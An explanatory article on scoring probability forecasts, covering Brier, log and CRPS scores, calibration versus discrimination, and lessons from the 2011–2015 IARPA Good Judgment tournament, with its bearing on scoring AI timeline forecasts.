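# Scoring stated probabilities for calibration, and what scoring can do for AI timeline forecasts

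## How a stated probability is scored

A probability forecast attaches a number to something that may or may not happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls by June. A single outcome seldom proves such a number wrong, since rain and dry weather both fit a forecast of 70%. But a long record of forecasts can be graded, and meteorologists worked out ways to do this in the middle of the twentieth century. Forecasting tournaments later adopted these methods for politics, economics and technology. In a tournament, many people state probabilities on the same questions, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score once the outcomes are known.

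AI forecasters mostly use probabilities to say when some stated level of AI will arrive. Such a forecast is called a *timeline*, and ideally it gives a probability for each date. The level is often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, or *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters define these levels differently, so two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may be talking about different events. The hope is that scoring will let people check timelines with explicit probabilities against events and compare them with each other, but whether it can depends a good deal on how the scores work.

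Two more words come up constantly. A forecaster's *prior* is the probability she states before the evidence in question arrives, and an *update* is her revision of it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose she puts 20% on AGI by 2035. She also thinks that AI systems have a 60% chance of passing some hard test this year if AGI is coming by then, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The systems pass. Her new probability is 0.6 × 0.2 divided by (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), which is one third. The calculation is easier in odds. She began at 1 to 4, and a pass was twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't, so she ends at 1 to 2. That factor of two is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule determines her new probability from the 20%, the 60% and the 30%, but those three numbers are her own judgments. Scoring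 is a way to find out whether such judgments can be trusted.

### The Brier score, the log score and a rule that fails

A question *resolves* when somebody settles it under its written criteria. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between p and y, (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The average score over many questions ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong.

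Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to stop forecasters from gaming their scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. His formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no rain" as well as "rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the version above on a yes-or-no question. Both scales are in use, so a Brier score is ambiguous by a factor of two unless its scale is stated. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

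The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The log score has no lower limit, so somebody who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterwards. The sign convention varies between authors. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats every score as a penalty, including the log score, so that lower is always better.

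Both scores are *proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and a strictly proper rule as one under which nothing else does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be what she really believes and p what she says. Her expected penalty is

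q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so her expected score is best only when she honestly reports q. For the log score, the expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is again highest at p = q.

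Suppose instead that the score is simply the probability given to the outcome, with no logarithm. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she states 70%, but 0.70 if she states 100%. If she believes q and states p, she expects (1 − q) + p(2q − 1). This is a straight line in p, so she does best by stating 100% when q is above 50% and 0% when it is below. A tournament that used this rule would collect many forecasts of 0% and 100%, and its organizers would learn little about what the entrants believed.

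On average, any proper score ranks a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two flawed forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In a set of twenty events, for example, nineteen happen. Anna said 99.9% each time and Ben said 80%. Anna has the better Brier score, 0.050 against 0.070 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ben has the better log score, −0.29 against −0.35, because Anna's one miss takes 6.9 points off her total before averaging. Gneiting and Raftery trace the difference to the decisions that a forecast might serve. Some people should act at a 5% risk and others only at 60%. The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, while the log score gives them more weight the closer they are to 0 or 1, without limit. The choice of score therefore matters a lot for forecasts of rare disasters, where the dispute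 is over whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%. The tournament site Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses a logarithmic score with refinements of its own.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% happen. *Discrimination* is how well her probabilities separate the events that happen from the ones that don't. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that showed some discrimination, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose. But they were not well calibrated, since rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

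In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that measure these abilities separately. Group the forecasts by the number stated. The *calibration error* is the average squared gap between each stated number and the frequency in its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. The base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it depends on the questions alone. Then

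Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

(The technical literature uses "reliability" for the calibration error and "resolution" for discrimination.)

Take 100 forecasts. Fifty are at 80%, and 35 of those events happen. Fifty are at 20%, and 10 of those happen. The base rate is 45 in 100, and on the 0-to-1 scale the parts are these:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
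|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.20)² | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.45)² + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.45)² | 0.0625 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |
| Brier score | 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 | 0.19 |

Brier's ten rain forecasts also scored 0.19, but on the 0-to-2 scale, so their average squared error was half as large.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three forecasters. The first is the real forecaster, who scores 0.19. The second is the same forecaster with her probabilities corrected in hindsight, who says 70% wherever she said 80% and scores 0.185. The third says 45% every time and scores 0.2475. The calibration error is the difference between the first two scores, 0.005, and discrimination is the difference between the last two,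 0.0625. Her overconfidence at 80% worsened her score only slightly, and nearly all of her advantage over the base rate comes from sorting the questions into likely and unlikely.

Zhu and Ebert note in training material on weather forecasts that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can never add discrimination. If events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance regularly happen 70% of the time, a reader can treat 80% as 70%. But if the forecaster gave likely and unlikely events the same probability, changing that number won't help the reader tell them apart.

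Developers of AI forecasting systems use the same two measures. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave AI agents 287 yes-or-no questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search only material from before that day. The leading agents had Brier scores of about 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, where a constant 50% forecast gets 0.25. Wang and colleagues also report calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecasts and frequencies across ten bins. They report it because a system can separate yes from no well and still be overconfident, which matters to anyone who weighs the stated probability against costs.

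Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that Murphy's split suits a run of forecasts about one kind of event, such as rain, but is less suited to tournaments with mixed questions. Across elections, stock indices and epidemics, a base rate of "yes" has no clear meaning, because whoever wrote the questions could have worded them the other way round. If the fifty questions at 20% in the example above are reworded as their negations, every forecast becomes 80%, and 75 of the 100 events in the reworded set happen. The Brier score is still 0.19, with a calibration error of 0.0025 and a base-rate uncertainty of 0.1875. But discrimination drops from 0.0625 to zero, even though the forecaster knows exactly as much as before. To deal with this, Merkle and Hartman average the split over many possible ways of grouping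 the answers. They also extend it to questions that stay open for months, where a tournament may average the daily scores.

The base-rate uncertainty also limits comparisons between forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same questions, because a good score may otherwise just reflect easy questions. A common remedy is a *skill score*, the share of a reference forecaster's error that the forecaster removes. Measured against a constant forecast of 45%, the worked example has a skill score of 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or about 23%. Skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of questions grows.

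### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who says 45% every time has a calibration error of zero if the events happen 45% of the time. But she has no discrimination, meaning that her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an extreme example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, are 0 and 0.25 respectively.

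*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the events, even the long-run frequency that the 50% forecaster had to know. The paper treats forecasting as a game against a hostile opponent who picks the sequence of events. If the forecaster's method is predictable, the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so that every stated probability ends up at least 50 points away from its frequency. But if the forecaster randomises, the opponent can know the method without knowing the next number. There are then methods that bring the stated probabilities and the frequencies as close together as one likes in the long run, whatever the sequence. These methods use only the past record of forecasts and outcomes, so a weather forecaster could apply them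 without knowing any meteorology.

Tougher calibration tests, such as checking only Mondays or only days that follow two wet days, don't obviously help. Lehrer showed in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that a forecaster can pass countably many such tests at once, including every test that a computer program could carry out, though no computer program could produce the forecasts. These theorems are about endless sequences, and nobody suspects tournament entrants of running such procedures, but they show that a forecaster can pass calibration tests while ignorant of the subject.

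Foster and Hart conclude that anyone looking for expertise should use the Brier score, because no procedure can push it to zero without real information. They also show that a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise, through a procedure they call *calibeating*. It works from another forecaster's predictions. Each time she says 80%, the procedure replaces her 80% with the frequency at which the event happened on the earlier occasions when she said 80%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by her entire calibration error, on any sequence of events. On a much longer record like the one in the table, it would lower the score from 0.19 to 0.185, but no further, because it still groups the events as she did.

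Some of this depends on the choice of score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is also calibrated under every other proper score with bounded penalties, a class that excludes the log score. Calibeating by the Brier measure, however, does not always carry over to other proper scores. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom matches the other's sorting by the Brier measure but falls short of it by another proper score. The simple running-average procedure still works for proper scores whose penalties vary smoothly enough with the forecast.

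The same work shows that calibration still matters, because calibrated forecasts are safe to act on even if an ignorant forecaster can produce them. Suppose a person takes each stated probability at face value and picks the action that is best if it is right. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration error, computed with a score built from her own gains and losses, equals her *regret*, which is how much more she could have gained by consistently responding to each stated number with some other action.

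### How many questions it takes

In the worked example, 35 of the 50 events given a probability of 80% happened, a rate of 70%. This suggests overconfidence, but a forecaster whose 80% is exactly right would see 35 or fewer happen about 6% of the time, so 50 questions at one stated probability are not quite enough to establish a ten-point error.

*Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives the standard calculation for how many observations are needed to test a proportion. If a forecaster states 80% and the true frequency is 70%, an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 137 resolved questions. If she states 70% and the true frequency is 80%, it requires 153. These questions must all have the same stated probability, so someone who spreads her forecasts evenly over ten levels would need well over a thousand to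 test each level this precisely. The questions must also be independent, and often they aren't, because a single election or market crash can decide a dozen at once.

Comparing two forecasters is no easier. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation posted on the forum LessWrong, compared a perfect forecaster with a noisy one. With 100 independent questions, a lot for a typical tournament, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

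The arrival of AGI, under any one definition, is a single event, so a person's probability for "AGI by 2035" will resolve only once. Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts. Any calibration record for AI forecasters therefore has to come from other questions, which is acceptable only if skill on those questions carries over to forecasting AGI.

### Forecasts spread over dates

A timeline forecast is a curve of probabilities over possible dates, and it can be scored too. The log score extends most directly to curves. The forecaster spreads a total probability of 1 over the dates as a *density*, measured in probability per year, and her score is the logarithm of the density at the date when the event occurs. Measuring density per month instead of per year divides it by twelve, which lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged.

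The naive rule can also be applied to probability densities, where the score is the density at the observed value. It gave bad results when Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest from a set of five weather-model runs. The runs agreed with each other too closely, and the typical error was 1.55 times what their spread suggested. Bell curves based on the runs therefore needed a wider spread. Under four proper scores, the best factor to multiply the spread by was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the naive rule, it was 0.05, which would have narrowed already overconfident forecasts to a twentieth of their width.

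One feature of the log score bothers some people. Only the density at the actual date counts, so a near miss earns nothing. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, gives credit for being close. Turn the curve into a cumulative one, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by date t. For each date there is then an ordinary yes-or-no question, "has it happened by t?", with an ordinary Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. The CRPS adds these up over all dates:

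CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{event has happened by t})² dt,

where the term in braces is 1 or 0. In this form it is a penalty, and its unit is years. If the forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is simply the number of years by which she missed.

Suppose that the event happens in 2030, and that three forecasters gave probabilities year by year:

| Forecast | Log score | CRPS, in years |
|---|---|---|
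| 25% on each year from 2028 to 2031 | −1.39 | 0.375 |
| 100% on 2029 | minus infinity | 1 |
| 25% on 2030, 75% on 2060 | −1.39 | 16.9 |

The forecaster who thought 2060 was the most likely date did as well on the log score as the one who clustered all the probability around 2030. But she did far worse on the CRPS than the forecaster who was certain and off by a year. Both results are reasonable because the two scores use different standards for a good timeline.

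The CRPS can't be fully computed until the event happens. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general version in which each date carries a weight chosen in advance. If all the weight is on dates up to the end of 2026, every term can be computed once 2026 is over, whether or not the event has occurred. This allows part of a timeline to be checked early, but two forecasters whose curves agree through the end of 2026 get the same score even if one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2090.

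Forecasters who don't want to give a full probability distribution often give an interval, such as 90% confidence that the date falls between 2029 and 2060. *Coverage*, the share of such intervals that contain the truth, is a weak check by itself because a forecaster can reach 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time. Gneiting and Raftery's *interval score* is the width of the interval plus, if the truth falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the distance from the nearest endpoint. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times that distance.

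A simulation compared three methods of producing 95% intervals on 100,000 forecasts. The intervals contained the outcome 95.01%, 95.08% and 94.98% of the time, so the methods were about equal in coverage. The third method had the narrowest intervals on average, 3.79 against 4.00 and 5.45, because it shrank the interval to a point exactly when the uncertainty was greatest. Its average penalty was 10.64, against 9.55 for the first method, whose intervals followed the true uncertainty at each step.

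### What a gap in log scores means

A gap of 0.02 in Brier scores has no obvious meaning on its own. A gap in total log scores does have one. Let two forecasters, A and B, give probabilities to the same run of outcomes. A's total is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities she gave to what happened, and likewise for B. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

total for A − total for B = log (probability A gave to the whole record / probability B gave to it).

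The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, with "A's probabilities are right" and "B's probabilities are right" as the two hypotheses. Gneiting and Raftery credit the observation to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. A reader can multiply her initial odds between A and B by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds.

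The forecaster's total log score on the 100 forecasts in the worked example is −56.97. Saying 45% every time would have scored −68.81. The difference of 11.84 is a likelihood ratio of about 139,000 to 1 in favour of her forecasts. With the labels corrected to 70% and 20%, the total would be −55.56, which is better by 1.41, a ratio of only about 4 to 1. A hundred questions are therefore enough to show that she can separate more likely events from less likely ones, but too few to show that her 80% should be 70%. At the same rate, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 106 questions at a stated 80%, and the example has only fifty.

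Probabilities can be multiplied across questions if the forecaster states each one after seeing the earlier outcomes, because the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole record. If she states them all on the same day and the outcomes are correlated, the product is wrong and the ratio is usually too extreme. For example, the outcomes of ten questions on ten AI benchmarks may all depend on whether one new model is good.

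The ratio also works for timeline forecasts when the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose A gave a 10% chance of AGI arriving within the year and B gave 30%. If it arrives, the evidence favours B by 3 to 1. If the year passes without it, the evidence favours A by 0.9 to 0.7, and a reader who had thought A and B equally likely to be right would move to 56% for A. If both kept giving the same chances each year, the evidence for A would reach 20 to 1 after twelve years without AGI.

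## The geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015: scoring first forecasts and their updates

Since AGI can arrive only once, calibration records have to come from other questions, and one of the largest comes from world politics. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about elections, conflicts, epidemics and markets. They could revise their forecasts whenever they liked, so the tournament recorded both their first forecasts and their updates.

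### Questions, entrants and results

IARPA named the programme Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Five research teams recruited forecasters, combined their forecasts with the teams' own methods, and sent an independent evaluator a probability for every open question every day. They faced about 100 questions a year. According to the US government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, IARPA aimed to improve on a benchmark, the unweighted average of a group's forecasts, by more than 50%. After two years one team, the Good Judgment Project, was about 70% ahead of the benchmark, more than the other four teams' combined gains. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania were among the project's leaders.

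*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. The 2,246 initial volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American (76%) and male (83%), and their average age was 36. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The rewards for accuracy were a place on a leaderboard and, for each year's top 2%, the title of *superforecaster* and a place in an elite team the following year.

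The project's leaders usually reported its margins as percentages. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* infers from the published tables that "X% better" meant an X% lower Brier score. Such a percentage is the same on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-2 scales, so it can be compared across the project's publications, which use both. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes of a 60% forecast that comes true, which gives 0.32, but prints 0.16, the value on the 0-to-1 scale. It reports average scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. These also seem to be on the 0-to-1 scale, since other work on the same tournament puts a typical untrained volunteer at 0.36 on the 0-to-2 scale, which is 0.18 on the 0-to-1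 scale.

Part of the winning margin came from how the project combined forecasts. It averaged the volunteers' log odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1 by raising the odds to a power. A power of 2, for example, turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, so 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that people who hold different evidence know more together than their average forecast suggests. This method beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

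The 2019 chapter also says that laypeople using the project's methods could be 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, even when the analysts had classified information. AI Impacts quotes a similar claim, that the project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%. According to the same quotation, superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about as much. If so, analysts with classified information and volunteers without it were about equally accurate when both traded in markets. The gap may therefore come more from the superforecasters and how they worked than from any weakness of the analysts.

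Superforecasters' numerical probabilities carried information that broad verbal categories would have lost. Intelligence analysts are supposed to use seven such categories, from "remote" to "almost certainly". When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the middle of seven corresponding bands, their mean Brier score worsened by 6.1%, or by 10.4% with bands of equal width. Untrained individuals' scores worsened by only 0.5% in both cases.

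### Scoring a forecast that changes

IARPA's evaluator computed a Brier score for each day a question was open, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman explain that this made every question count equally. With a single average over all days, a question that stayed open for a year would have outweighed dozens that closed within a week.

Good Judgment scored its own volunteers in much the same way. A forecast stood until the volunteer revised it. For days before her first forecast, and for questions she skipped, she received the average score of her experimental group. She therefore gained by answering questions on which she expected to beat the average, and by revising whenever she thought she could improve her forecast.

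Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, the event then happens, and each day's forecast is scored on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecaster A says 50% for 50 days and then 90%. Her daily score is 0.25 at first and 0.01 afterwards, which averages 0.13. Forecaster B says 70% throughout and scores 0.09. A finished much closer to the truth, but her first 50 days left her with a worse average. If she had moved to 90% after 33 days, her average would have been slightly better than B's. Averaging daily scores therefore rewards forecasters for starting close to the truth and moving early, which suits a decision-maker who may need the forecast on any day.

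But the average doesn't show whether a forecaster updated. Somebody who said 64% throughout would also score 0.13. B's win also doesn't show that B handles news well. Suppose A moved because of a report that was nine times as likely if the event was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, this takes A from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The same report should have raised B's odds from 7 to 3 (70%) to 21 to 1 (about 95%). B ignored strong evidence and still won, because B's prior was higher. Scoring the first and last forecasts separately would reveal this, since A would get 0.25 and then 0.01, while B would get 0.09 both times. Even then, one question can't show whether B's 70% was good judgment or luck.

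There is a less obvious problem with questions that close as soon as the event happens. If a question's length is fixed, a forecaster gets her best expected average by reporting her current belief every day. Suppose instead that she sees a 50% chance of a treaty being signed on day 10 of a 100-day question, and no chance after that. If the parties sign, her first ten days make up the whole average. If they don't, those days make up only a tenth of it, and she can say 0% for the other ninety. When she states p for the first ten days, her expected score is

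0.5 × (1 − p)² + 0.5 × 0.1 × p²,

which is lowest at p = 91%, although she believes 50%. The example is extreme, but the incentive always runs towards overstating the chance of an early "yes". Questions about whether AI will reach some level by a given date have the same form.

### Training, teams and elite teams

Good Judgment randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to test what improves forecasts. In the first year, some received no training and others took a module of about 45 minutes. One version taught them to imagine a wider range of scenarios. The other taught them to reason about probability by looking up how often similar events have happened, averaging several estimates, and watching for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams of up to 25.

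Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Team members did better than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who did better than people with no contact. The benefits of the short module lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months and remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early people first forecast and how often they revised.

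Their 2014 paper also scores different stages of a question separately. These are the second-year averages, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
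| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The untrained individuals' first forecasts were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.50 on this scale for a yes-or-no question. Superforecasters scored as well in the first week as untrained individuals did in the last. Every group improved over time, but not only through skill at updating, since forecasting also gets easier as a deadline approaches and less can still happen.

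Murphy's decomposition separates gains in calibration from gains in discrimination. Training improved calibration in both years, though the effect only just reached statistical significance, and teamwork improved it in the second year. There was much stronger evidence in both years that training and teamwork each improved discrimination. Superforecasters did better on both measures than trained members of ordinary teams.

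The superforecaster result is harder to interpret than the others. The project put 60 top performers, five from each first-year condition, into five elite teams. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year had been luck. But the project kept no comparable group of top performers out of the elite teams, so the comparison mixes the effect of having skilled teammates with the skill of the people selected. It also reflects effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

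Calibration was worst at 100%. When volunteers said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to a lack of updating, but the early forecasts were already overconfident when volunteers made them.

### How accurate forecasters updated

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used all four years of the tournament, with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions, to find out which updating habits go with accuracy. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. For each person they measured how many different forecasts she made per question, how large her changes were, and how often she re-entered her previous number. They measured these habits on a random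 half of her questions and her accuracy on the other half, and repeated this with fifty different splits, so that a lucky streak on one set of questions couldn't make a habit look good.

Most people revised rarely. They made an average of 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their probabilities by an average of 20 percentage points. In about a fifth of all forecasts, people restated their previous probability. People who revised more often were more accurate, as were people who made smaller changes. Those who restated their forecasts were slightly less accurate.

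On the 0-to-2 scale, the statistical model predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained volunteer with average habits. Her predicted score would be 0.33 if she made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 if she made 1.1. It would also be 0.33 if she moved her forecasts by 10 points on average, and 0.39 if she moved them by 31. Restating a forecast made less difference, with predicted scores of 0.35 for a volunteer who restated 1% of the time and 0.37 for one who restated 37% of the time.

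These habits were very stable, but when Atanasov and colleagues added each person's accuracy on the first half of her questions, that track record became by far the strongest predictor, and the habits added only a little. They think the habits are mainly useful where no track record exists, for example with new recruits or with questions about disruptive technologies that won't resolve for a long time. Those would include questions about AI timelines, but half the questions in the study lasted 81 days or less, so applying its findings to AI timelines is a large extrapolation.

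Dividing people at the median on both frequency and size gives four groups, again on the 0-to-2 scale:

| Updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best and worst groups differ by 0.140. Calibration accounts for 0.021 of this and discrimination for 0.119, or 85%. People who made small, frequent updates did better mainly because they were better at telling which events would happen.

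*Small steps to accuracy* also scores first and last forecasts separately, whereas the daily average combines them. People who made small updates had much better first forecasts, but by the last forecast their advantage had shrunk to about a third of its initial size. Frequent updaters had no advantage on their first forecasts and a large one on their last. So frequent updaters gained by following the news, while small updaters gained mostly from good priors, which left them less to correct.

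Telling everybody to make smaller updates would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recomputed each person's forecasts with every update scaled up or down by as much as 30%. Shrinking the updates worsened the Brier score of the final forecasts by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved it by about 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. On this test, the volunteers reacted slightly too little to news.

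Another test in the same study seems to point the other way. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of her own next update, because if she could, she should have moved already. It follows that her successive changes are uncorrelated. On average their squares must add up to the expected squared distance between her first forecast, p, and the outcome:

expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p).

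Somebody who starts at 20% should expect the squares of her changes to add up to 0.16, counting the final jump to 0 or 1. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed this total as a benchmark. A forecaster who regularly exceeds it moves too much for the uncertainty she claimed at the start. Forecasters who made large updates exceeded it by 0.074 on average, and those who made small updates by only 0.006.

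Bad priors are a likely explanation for how forecasters can react too little and still move too much. Suppose a forecaster says 90% when the evidence supports 50%, and never revises. When the question resolves, her forecast moves by 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the expected squared change is 0.41, far above the benchmark of 0.09, even though she never overreacted to anything.

About 73% of the questions depended on timing, and nothing had changed by the deadline. A forecaster does well on such questions by lowering her probability a little each week, so she makes small, frequent updates. On the remaining questions, small updates were still associated with greater accuracy, but the association was weaker and not statistically significant.

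This habit can also lead to bad scores. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anybody by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for such a period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. One outcome is not enough to conclude that the trained teams had reasoned badly.

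### Comparing forecasters on unequal questions

Volunteers chose their own questions, so a raw average would favour those who chose easy ones. Both research groups therefore standardised the scores. For each question they took a person's Brier score, subtracted the mean score of everyone who answered, and divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0.05 on an easy question with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 becomes −1, as does a score of 0.60 on a hard question with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

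A standardised score measures how a forecaster compares with the field, but not how good the field was. If every forecaster of a new technology makes the same mistake, they will all look average. Dividing by the spread also gives extra weight to questions on which forecasters nearly agreed. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether this affected their conclusions by subtracting the mean without dividing, and the conclusions held.

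The competing teams had to answer every question every day, which allowed a fuller comparison. Merkle and Hartman applied their version of Murphy's decomposition for mixed questions, weighted so that each question counts equally, to four of the tournament's forecasting systems on 76 questions. On the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, the systems scored 0.353, 0.320, 0.333 and 0.349. The system with the worst score, 0.353, had the best discrimination, 0.607 against 0.597 for the winner, but also the largest calibration error, 0.198 against 0.149. Removing all the calibration errors in hindsight would put the last-placed system first, with 0.162 against 0.172. It may therefore have been the better choice for a buyer who could recalibrate it.

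### Prizes and luck

Under a proper score, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that a forecaster who only wants to come first can do better by misstating it. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and her only rival believes 90%. If both are honest, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

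Witkowski and colleagues name the Good Judgment Project as a contest that selects people this way, because it gave superforecaster status to the top 2%. They offer no evidence that its volunteers exaggerated. The volunteers were somewhat overconfident, but we can't tell from their forecasts alone whether this was honest error or strategy. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, provides a clearer case of strategy. Andrew Landgraf, who won its 2017 contest on college basketball, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

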